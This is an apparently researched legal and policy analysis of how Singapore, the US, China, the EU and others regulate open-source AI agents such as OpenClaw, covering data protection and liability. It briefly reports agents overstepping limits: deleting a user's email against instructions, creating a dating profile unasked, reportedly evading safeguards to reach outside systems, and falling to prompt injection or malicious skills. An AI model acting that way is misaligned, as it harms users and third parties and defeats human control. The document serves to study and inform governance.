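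IMDA wants the system to enforce human approval and says users should test whether this works. They might tell the agent to "clean up the folder", check that it shows what it plans to delete and waits, then refuse permission and see what it does. IMDA also recommends running such tests on long, multi-step jobs. This is good advice, because Summer Yue's agent followed her instruction on a small test inbox but lost the instruction when her real inbox proved too large.

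The stop switch, the logs and the rules on outgoing connections should also be out of the agent's reach. IMDA says an agent that can turn these off "is not contained". Yue tried to stop her agent by chat, so she depended on the same software that was deleting her mail. By default, OpenClaw saves its logs in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart, so a user who restarts the machine to stop a runaway agent may also erase the evidence.

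Whoever runs the agent must do almost all of this work. IMDA acknowledges that OpenClaw's default settings are permissive, but it asks users to tighten them rather than asking the maintainers to change them. It also warns users about malicious skills but doesn't ask ClawHub to act.

Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed the case study into six points for individuals and ten for organisations. It recommends only to organisations that they give the agent its own credentials and send its traffic through a checkpoint. Neither list mentions a stop switch. The shorter list suits what people will realistically do at home, but it leaves them depending mainly on their own care in choosing skills and limiting access.

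Companies may find the advice harder to ignore than individuals will. According to MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026), the case study is a sign of what regulators will expect from businesses that deploy agents. Singapore plans to keep revising the framework, and IMDA published an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued Updated Model AI Governance Framework* (2026).

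### American standards and joint guidance

The United States has focused on technical standards, which companies adopt voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agents that covers industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on a proposed project to give agents identities, so that a website or company system could identify which agent was making a request, for whom, and with what permission.

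Giving agents identities could help with disputes like Amazon's with Meta over Muse, because a shop could admit some agents and refuse others. It suits OpenClaw less well, because anyone can change the code to leave the identity out. A shop also can't tell from a valid identity whether the agent is following its owner's instructions or a stranger's email.

NIST's earlier tests suggest that a security standard for agents would need frequent updates. In January 2025 its AI safety institute reported attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one, designed for that model, 81%. Newer models are more resistant, but an agent that passes a fixed set of tests may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

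The cyber security agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also published joint guidance on agents in 2026. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data. Their guidance resembles Singapore's advice and is also voluntary.

### China's orders, advice and subsidies

In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in government offices while other parts of the state were paying companies to build on it. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Several had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and possibly remove them.

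Some notices only required staff to get approval before using OpenClaw. Others banned certain employees from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One person told Bloomberg that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the exact terms aren't public. Banning it on personal phones makes some sense if the phones hold work logins, but it also gives employers a say over devices their employees own.

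Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that a national vulnerability database advised OpenClaw users among the general public to run the latest official version, limit its exposure to the internet and give it minimal permissions. On 22 March two national cybersecurity bodies issued guidelines for individuals, businesses, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) says individuals should install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated virtual machine or container, without administrator powers or sensitive personal data.

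The guidelines ask cloud providers to assess and strengthen the servers they rent out and to build in security protections. This is the most useful part of the guidelines because a hosting company can protect thousands of servers at once, while each customer can fix only their own.

Cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups using OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax released their own versions, which they advertised as installable with one click. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief March 12 MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reported that the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing network, was offering each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw. Tokens are small pieces of text that companies use to measure and charge for language model use.

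These policies are less contradictory than they look, because a government can want agents in most workplaces and still keep an immature one off a bank's computers. In 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026). Cities that subsidise OpenClaw products could still give the national advice more force by requiring safe default settings in return.

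In May three national authorities published a broader policy, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent can make alone. It also calls for users to always have the final say. By that standard, Jack Luo's agent should have asked him before it created a dating profile, and OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval is hard to defend.

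For sensitive sectors, the policy tells regulators to decide which uses of agents to permit and to apply measures such as registration, testing and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, it relies mainly on companies assessing themselves and on the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. A recall could work for a version that Tencent or MiniMax distributes, because the company could withdraw or update it, but it would hardly work for OpenClaw itself, because nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded the code.

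Much of the policy directs authorities to study or explore measures, so companies have few new obligations until regulators write detailed rules. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". This may be a sensible way to regulate a new technology, but people who install an agent early have less protection than those who wait.

The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September, focuses more on agents than earlier versions and calls for better security in open-source software. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they supervise companies.

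On 4 November Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and other organisations launched a voluntary convention on agents. Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) presents it as a way to carry out the May policy's call for self-regulation. The eight commitments listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) include stronger security and user protection, but also faster adoption of agents by industry. Tencent and Alibaba could make the security commitment more concrete by turning on a sandbox in their easy-to-install versions of OpenClaw, because people who choose those versions are probably among the least likely to set one up themselves.

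### How European law treats free software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning whoever puts a product on the market under the Act's rules. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* gives the maximum fine for a manufacturer as €15 million or, for a business, 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover.

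The Act covers only products that someone supplies commercially. Makers of free open-source software don't have a manufacturer's duties if they don't earn money from it, even when other companies fund the work or contribute code. A non-profit's development work is also exempt if it spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit purposes. OpenAI's support therefore doesn't by itself make OpenClaw a commercial product.

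The hundreds of people who contributed code to OpenClaw 2.0 aren't responsible under the Act either. Responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance.

The Act does not cover individuals who give software away. When thousands of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet in January, the project did not yet have a foundation. Even if the whole Act had already applied, it would probably have required nothing of Steinberger, as long as he wasn't making money from the software.

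Organisations are only partly exempt. The Act defines an open-source steward as an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and has a main role in keeping that software viable. The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies, because it looks after OpenClaw, and companies such as Microsoft and MiniMax have built products on it.

Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to build secure software and handle vulnerabilities effectively. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) adds that stewards must notify authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their projects. OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* notes that authorities can order a steward to correct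 a failure to meet these duties. But they can't fine a steward for any violation, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

These duties may not change OpenClaw much. The Foundation could write a good policy for handling vulnerabilities and still leave the sandbox off. Authorities might object, but Article 24 doesn't clearly require a steward to choose different settings.

Treating stewards lightly makes sense because many volunteers would stop publishing free software if they faced fines of millions of euros over it, and companies throughout Europe rely on that software. But the exemption depends on how someone supplies the software, not on how much harm it can do, so a free agent with access to a user's inbox and passwords gets the same light treatment as a free calculator app.

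The Act also requires little of marketplaces for free software. Hosting programs on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor, so ClawHub would have a distributor's duties only if it supplied skills commercially. People who write free skills will usually be exempt as well. The Foundation's duties as a steward might extend to ClawHub, but the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to check each free skill for malware.

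### When a seller becomes the manufacturer

A company that sells a small computer with OpenClaw already installed is the manufacturer of that product and has to meet the Act's full requirements. According to Orrick, the company must exercise due diligence over the components it uses, but it isn't responsible for making OpenClaw comply as a separate component.

The company has to assess the product's security risks, test it regularly and normally deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years. It can't use its own costs or business strategy to decide how much risk is acceptable. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose.

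That last rule could matter a lot for prompt injection. No seller can rule out these attacks, so sellers would have to limit the damage, for example by offering an agent that can read mail but not send it. The Act also requires products to have secure default settings. A seller would struggle to justify leaving the sandbox off by default in a product that reads strangers' emails and can run commands.

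Even if its software is free, a company may still count as a manufacturer if it offers the software to make money from other products, or requires users to provide personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. Nvidia could conceivably qualify, because NemoClaw is free but may bring customers to its model service and chips. Nvidia could argue that NemoClaw also works with other companies' models, so its status is far from clear.

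Selling help with free software is less likely to trigger the full duties. Under the Commission's guidance, offering separate, optional paid support doesn't count as putting the software on the market. The Act's introduction is a little stricter, since it lists charging more than cost for support among the possible signs of commercial activity. Fermigier also cites a working group of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, which considers installing or configuring existing software for a client a service. A consultant could therefore charge to install OpenClaw on a client's laptop without becoming the software's manufacturer, even if the client ended up with unsafe settings.

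A company can also sell one edition of a product and give away another. The Commission's guidance allows it to be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. Fermigier argues that no language version of the Act says this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", while the French refers to "the manufacturer", which seems to prevent a company from having both roles for the same product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, but the guidance is not legally binding.

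This question could affect how safe OpenClaw products are. If the guidance is right, a company could sell an edition with the sandbox on and give away a nearly identical one with the sandbox off. The company would have only a steward's duties for the free edition, even though more people would probably use it.

### Which European duties apply now

Manufacturers have had to report some attacks since 11 September 2026, and their main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The steward's duties also start on the later date.

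According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report for those is due within a month.

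These duties cover products already on the market. If attackers exploited a flaw in OpenClaw today, every company in Europe selling a product built on it might have to report the attack, provided its product contained the faulty code and that code was reachable. The OpenClaw Foundation wouldn't yet have to report anything, although it would be best able to fix the flaw for everyone.

The rule on severe incidents may also help authorities learn of some prompt injections that no user or victim has made public. Fermigier explains that a manufacturer must report an incident such as malicious code running in its product even if nobody has identified a flaw. If a hostile email caused a paid agent to install malware, the agent's seller would probably have to report it.

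The system isn't fully ready. In mid-September, Fermigier reported that companies had to enter their reports by hand in about twenty fields. The EU also hadn't officially published any of the harmonised standards that would help manufacturers show they comply. Small companies can't be fined merely for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Hosted agents largely fall outside the Act, because it covers software that customers install or otherwise operate themselves. A company that sells a version of OpenClaw for download has a manufacturer's duties, while one that runs the same agent on its own servers may not. A separate EU directive regulates the security of medium-sized and large cloud providers, so hosted agents face some regulation, but companies may still have a reason to host agents rather than sell them as software.

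The Act places no duties on a person who runs OpenClaw at home, whereas Singapore's advice gives that person most of the work. But the Act also gives them little protection if they download the free version, because there may be no manufacturer who has to make its settings safe. From December 2027, the full security requirements will protect people who buy a product built on OpenClaw, but those who install OpenClaw from GitHub will still have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

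## Data protection law when an agent handles personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can cover an agent that nobody sold, because it applies according to who uses information about other people. The Cyber Resilience Act instead depends on how someone supplies software.

Suppose Anna lives in the Netherlands and runs OpenClaw on her laptop, with a language model from an American company. She has asked the agent to turn her recent messages into a to-do list, which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a typical use. Her friend Ben emails that he has cancer and asks for a lift to chemotherapy on Thursday. The agent sends his email to the model provider and saves a note about the appointment in its memory. Two days later, a stranger who wants to buy Anna's bicycle asks to collect it on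 Thursday. The agent replies that Anna will be driving Ben to chemotherapy.

A stranger now knows about Ben's illness, even though nobody attacked the agent and its reply was accurate. Ben probably doesn't know that Anna uses an agent.

### Who the controller is

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are used. Most duties fall on the controller, who must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people about the use, keep the data secure and answer requests to see or delete them. To use health data, the controller also needs the person's explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions.

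The agent can't be the controller, because only a person or an organisation can. Anna is the obvious candidate, since she installed the agent, connected her inbox, chose the model and asked for the to-do list. She didn't decide to tell the buyer about Ben, but that probably wouldn't excuse her. Richard Nevinson of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in October that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). He was talking about organisations, but the same reasoning would apply to any controller.

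OpenClaw's maintainers are unlikely to be controllers, because they never receive Ben's email and have no use for it. Lack of access alone doesn't rule it out, though. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland could be jointly responsible for notes that members took while preaching door to door, even if the organisation never saw the notes. But the organisation coordinated and encouraged the preaching, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers don't know that Anna exists.

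The GDPR also requires protective default settings, which might have made the agent ask before replying to a stranger. However, that duty binds controllers, and the law only encourages software makers to design products that help controllers comply.

### Whether the household exemption covers Anna

The GDPR's exemption for an individual's "purely personal or household activity" gives Anna a better defence than blaming the software. The regulation's introduction gives private correspondence as an example of such activity.

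The Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly in cases decided under an earlier law with nearly the same wording. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. The exemption didn't cover her because anyone on the internet could read the page. In 2014 the court ruled that the exemption didn't cover František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street and the house opposite. The Jehovah's Witnesses couldn't rely on it either, because their preaching reached beyond their own private lives.

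Anna's position is stronger than any of these. She was organising her week and selling a used bicycle, and the agent told one person about Ben's illness. The exemption probably covers her. A court could argue, following the Ryneš case, that her agent reached outside her private life when it answered a stranger, but people often write to strangers about private matters, and one careless sentence doesn't turn a private errand into a public activity. If the agent had posted the same sentence on Moltbook, where anyone could read it, the Lindqvist ruling would count heavily against her.

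The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, made a similar distinction for smart glasses in October. According to its release, republished by Europrivacy (2026), someone who posts a recording on a public social media account is a controller, while someone who records friends or uses the glasses to translate a private conversation is exempt. The Board's statement concerns glasses, but an agent raises much the same problem, because with either, other people may not know that a device is handling their data.

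Anna's exemption would be much less secure if she used the same inbox for freelance work. The exemption covers only purely personal activity, so the GDPR may apply when her agent drafts invoices, even if it doesn't apply when the agent answers friends. If she bought and sold bicycles for a living, the reply to the buyer would be business correspondence.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for individual users on 27 October. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the AEPD warns that a user's authorisation doesn't cover other people's data in the user's contacts, chats and files, and that users may be responsible for actions they authorise. This is good advice, but the household exemption makes it hard to enforce against Anna.

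Abolishing the exemption would create worse problems. Anna would need a legal ground to keep her friends' letters and would have to send a privacy notice to people who wrote to her. But the exemption made more sense when a private individual could do only limited damage with an address book than it does now that they can run software that reads every message and answers strangers overnight.

### What the model provider owes Ben

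A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. It must follow the controller's instructions and work under a contract that sets out what it may do. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

Anna's model provider could be either a processor or a controller. Large providers generally treat themselves as processors under their business terms, which usually cover customers who pay through an API key, and as controllers for consumer subscriptions. The provider's duties towards Ben may therefore depend on how Anna pays for the model, which Ben can't know.

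According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, so Anna's exemption doesn't cover her provider. If the provider is a processor, it must keep Ben's email secure and follow the controller's instructions. But only the controller has to inform Ben and answer his requests, so if Anna is the only controller and the GDPR doesn't apply to her, nobody has to. The provider must report a breach of its own systems to its customer, Anna.

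Training is the clearest example of a provider using data for itself. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents could reach. The Commission leads EU supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It told the companies that such training is "not compliant with the GDPR", and they committed not to do it.

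This protects Ben without requiring anything of Anna. The Commission raised the situation of people who write to an agent's user without knowing about the agent, but its statement is mainly about training. A ban on training doesn't stop a provider from processing Ben's email to produce the agent's next action, and it wouldn't have stopped the agent from telling the bicycle buyer.

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, usually by requiring approved contract terms or an official finding that the other country protects data adequately. These restrictions bind only the controllers and processors that the GDPR covers, so if Anna is exempt, they don't bind her when the email is sent to the United States. A provider that offers its service to Europeans will usually have duties of its own, wherever its servers are.

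### What the duties on security and automated decisions add

Controllers and processors must take security measures that match the risk. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a detailed guide from February, explains what this could mean for an agent. It recommends a minimum standard called the Rule of 2, which software engineers first developed for web browsers. An agent may do at most two of these things without supervision:

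1. Process content that the user doesn't control.
2. Access sensitive information.
3. Take actions automatically.

The AEPD's example of an unacceptable setup is an agent that reads incoming email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies by itself. Anna's agent had this setup. The AEPD's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the AEPD's third condition covers any automatic action, including deleting files or rewriting the agent's memory.

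Anna could have complied by approving each reply before it went out. She would then have seen the sentence about Ben's chemotherapy and could have deleted it. The AEPD also recommends giving an agent no more data than its task needs. In its example, an agent checking whether an employee is on a guest list asks the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. An agent arranging a bicycle sale needs to know only that Anna is busy on Thursday.

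The AEPD wrote the guide for organisations and expressly excluded domestic use, noting only that such use may also raise legal compliance questions.

A controller that suffers a data breach usually has to notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Revealing a cancer diagnosis to a stranger could well count as high risk. If Anna is exempt, she doesn't have to tell the regulator or Ben.

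The rules on automated decisions add almost nothing to Ben's protection. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but the agent revealed something about Ben without making a decision about him. The AEPD likewise treats an agent's emails as a confidentiality risk that can arise outside the rules on automated decisions. Those rules would matter if an insurer's agent read about Ben's cancer and refused him cover.

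Europe's AI Act doesn't fill the gap either. In *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts explained that the Act requires the provider of a system that deals directly with people to make clear to them that they are in contact with an AI. The bicycle buyer might therefore learn that an agent wrote the reply, but Ben wouldn't learn that an agent had read his email.

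If Ben finds out anyway and asks Anna to erase the information, she can delete the agent's note, but the email may also be in OpenClaw's transcripts and the provider's records, and nobody can make the bicycle buyer forget the information. The AEPD advises users that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects, and that telling an assistant to forget something has none of those effects.

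### If Anna's employer installs the agent

Now suppose Anna works for a travel agency that has connected OpenClaw to its staff's inboxes. Ben, a customer, writes to postpone a holiday because of his chemotherapy, and OpenClaw mentions the chemotherapy to another customer.

The travel agency is the controller and can't use the household exemption. It needs both a legal ground for giving Ben's email to an agent and an exception that lets it use his health data. It must sign a contract with the model provider and tell customers which outside companies receive their data. The AEPD adds that the controller should document where the data go and identify the role of every company involved.

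These duties are hard to meet when an agent handles whatever data it receives. In its January report on agents, the ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly and let it process more information than the task requires. A travel agency could more easily justify an agent that changes bookings than one with general instructions to help the staff.

The agency would remain responsible even if Anna had connected her own copy of OpenClaw to the work inbox. According to Hennis, the AEPD tells employees not to connect work email to a personal AI account, and treats client data as the organisation's responsibility. The trade magazine Computable reported that an employee of a Dutch medical practice had entered patients' records into a chatbot against the practice's rules, and that the Dutch data protection authority had received a breach report. The law firm Pinsent Masons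 noted that the authority had seen an increase in such reports.

Those cases involved staff pasting data into a chatbot. An agent can fetch the data itself, so relying on staff to leave out sensitive details protects a company less than it did with chatbots.

Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that under UK law, which closely follows the GDPR, responsibility also lies with the business that uses the agent and mostly not with the company that built it. This helps Ben because he can complain to the travel agency he wrote to, and then to a regulator, without first working out which software caused the leak.

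### If a company hosts the agent

Anna might instead use a hosted agent such as Muse or a dot for her private email. The household exemption could still cover her, but not the company that runs the agent. The European Data Protection Board made this point about smart glasses when it said that manufacturers and app providers can't transfer their own obligations to users.

The hosting company could argue that it is only Anna's processor because it answers email on her instructions. The AEPD supports this view when an organisation hires another company to run its agent. The argument is weaker for a consumer product, since the hosting company chooses the model, designs the memory and decides how long to keep records. It is probably a controller for at least some of this processing, and certainly one if it uses the email to train its models.

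As a controller, it would have trouble finding a legal ground for using Ben's health data. Anna can't consent for him, and nobody has asked Ben, who doesn't know there is anything to consent to. A Norwegian decision from October suggests that regulators won't accept a poorly supported legal ground. The authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million for using data that revealed people's sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on consent collected by the dating app Grindr, but that consent turned out to be invalid.

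Applied strictly, this reasoning could make it unlawful for a hosted agent to read almost any inbox, because people often mention their health to friends. Regulators may avoid that result by treating the company as a processor for the user's private tasks. But this would bring back the original problem, because the only controller would again be an individual exempt from the law.

Even so, the GDPR places more duties on a company that hosts an agent than on anyone involved in Anna's own copy of OpenClaw. A free agent that someone runs at home for private purposes can fall outside both the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act.

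### If a malicious skill causes the leak

Finally, suppose Anna is using OpenClaw at home again, and a skill from ClawHub copies the agent's memory to a criminal's server.

The skill's author chose to take Ben's data and decided how to use it, so the author is a controller who has broken many of the GDPR's rules and probably criminal law too. This is little help to Ben, because the author is likely to be anonymous and in another country. ClawHub distributed the skill but never handled Ben's email, so it is probably neither a controller nor a processor of that email. The model provider may not have been involved, because the skill could read the memory file directly from Anna's disk.

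Ben would be better off if the same theft were from the travel agency. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack doesn't in itself prove that it was inadequate. A company that gave an unreviewed skill access to its customers' email would struggle to prove that its security was adequate.

| Situation | Who has GDPR duties over the leak | Ben's position |
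|---|---|---|
| Anna runs the agent at home | Probably nobody | Nobody has to tell him or answer his requests |
| Anna's employer runs it | The employer | He can complain to a business he knows |
| A company hosts it for Anna | The company, though it may call itself a processor | He can complain if he finds out |
| A malicious skill steals the data from Anna's laptop | The skill's author | He has rights against someone he can't find |

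Ben may still be able to sue for damages under ordinary national law, which doesn't depend on the GDPR. But the duty to tell him about the leak would normally come from the GDPR, and in the first and last situations probably no one would tell him.

### What regulators have done so far

The Dutch authority was among the first to warn about OpenClaw by name, urging people on 12 February not to use the agent on systems with private or confidential data. Aerdts repeated this advice to parliament in April and acknowledged that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an AI assistant does. Following the warning would have spared Anna the problem, but she would have had to keep the agent out of her inbox.

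The UK was slower to treat agents as urgent. MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner* reported that, after the Dutch warning, the head of the ICO called agents a future concern. The ICO's January report had already concluded that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use, and had listed the difficulty of telling controllers from processors as a new risk.

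By October the ICO was more active, announcing that ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. It also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about how they test and deploy agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026). This followed reports that agents had evaded safeguards and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face.

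The ICO then asked for evidence on how organisations control agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that one theme was who counts as the controller, and that the answers would inform a legally backed code of practice. Ten months after its first report, the ICO was still collecting views on the most basic question in Anna's case. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

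South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has gone further in questioning the law itself. MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026) reported that in March the PIPC raised the concern that an agent's authority could grow unintentionally as it connects more services. Anna's leak happened this way. She had reasons to let the agent read her mail and to let it answer buyers, and the harm came from combining the two permissions.

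In August, the PIPC (2026) acknowledged that a law based largely on consent works poorly for agents, because an agent plans its own steps and may need new consent whenever it connects to another service. The regulator called for a new way of assigning accountability and promised a reform plan by the end of the year. More consent requests wouldn't help Ben much, since Anna would be the one receiving them.

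Regulators have had most success with large companies. The Irish regulator had identifiable companies to negotiate with, and it obtained their commitments on training without announcing a fine. It has threatened further action if they break those commitments. When someone runs OpenClaw on a private laptop, a regulator can warn the user but may have no one it can order to act.

### How California's law differs

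The California Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three conditions. The company must have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households in specified ways such as buying or selling it, or earn at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

If Anna and Ben lived in California, Anna would have no duties under this law, and no court would need to decide whether her bicycle sale was purely personal. Her employer might have no duties either. A travel agency with ten employees and $3 million in revenue would probably fall outside the law, whereas the GDPR covers businesses of any size. The OpenClaw Foundation is a non-profit, so the law wouldn't normally apply to it even if it received personal data.

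The law covers companies as large as Meta and OpenAI. It counts health information and the contents of private email as sensitive, and in some circumstances people can tell a company to limit how it uses such data. They can also ask what data a company holds about them. Ben can use these rights only if he knows which company has his email.

Ben's right to have the email deleted is weaker still. The law lets people demand the deletion of information that a company collected from them, but the hosting company or model provider got Ben's email from Anna's account. Read literally, the law therefore gives Ben no right to demand the deletion of what Anna's agent supplied about him, although Anna can demand the deletion of what she supplied about herself.

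## Who should bear the duty: liability law and the arguments

Liability law decides who has to compensate people for harm, and sometimes who has to stop causing it. It also gives a company that expects to pay for a leak a reason to prevent it. At present, people harmed by an open agent usually bear the loss themselves, because they would have to find someone to sue and prove that this person was careless.

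### Europe's new law on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, the manufacturer must pay, even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract, so terms like Moltbook's, which make users "solely responsible", wouldn't protect a manufacturer.

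The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the company's servers. It therefore covers Muse and dots, which the Cyber Resilience Act largely leaves out, and any version of OpenClaw that a company sells.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. According to the introduction to the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company selling OpenClaw therefore couldn't defend itself by saying, as Steinberger did, that the tool was "simply not done yet". Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but prompt injection is too well known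 for that defence to apply.

Like the main duties in the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A person whose files OpenClaw deletes therefore can't sue the OpenClaw Foundation under the directive, as long as the Foundation stays non-commercial. If a company builds OpenClaw into a product it sells, that company is liable for OpenClaw's defects and the Foundation still isn't.

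Even when a company sells the agent, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It leaves out breaches of privacy and purely financial losses, which together made up most of the harm that agents caused in 2026.

| Loss | Would the directive cover it if a company had sold the agent in Europe? |
|---|---|
| Summer Yue's deleted emails | Only if she never used them for work and couldn't restore them for free |
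| More than 500 messages from Chris Boyd's agent | No |
| The gym customer's place on the waiting list | No |
| A stranger learning that Ben has cancer | No, though data protection law might help |
| Money stolen with passwords that a skill copied | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

### Laws and rulings against blaming the AI

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers volunteers and home users as well as companies. If the gym booking had taken place in California, neither Andrew nor Anthropic could have defended against a claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

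The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing anyone. An injured person would usually rely on California's general rule, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. The maintainers could blame the user's settings, the user could blame the skill, and the skill marketplace could blame the model.

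In 2024, Air Canada lost a case over a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer and the airline had refused to honour. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements, just as it was for the rest of its website. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The facts were also simple, because the airline had put its chatbot on its own website to talk to its customers.

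A German court went further in a judgment dated 28 May 2026. The case, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. The summaries had described a Munich publisher as known for dubious business practices, apparently because the AI confused it with other companies. None of the pages Google linked to made that connection.

The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, since only Google controls the AI and its algorithms. Google argued that readers could check the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the chance to check a false statement doesn't usually excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries gave readers no hint that they might be unreliable. They also noted that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusation. If Google weren't liable, the publisher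 could have had no remedy.

The judgment is an interim order to stop repeating the claims and doesn't award damages. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly, and that the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for its output. That conclusion is premature because the higher courts have yet to rule, but it describes the direction of the decisions well.

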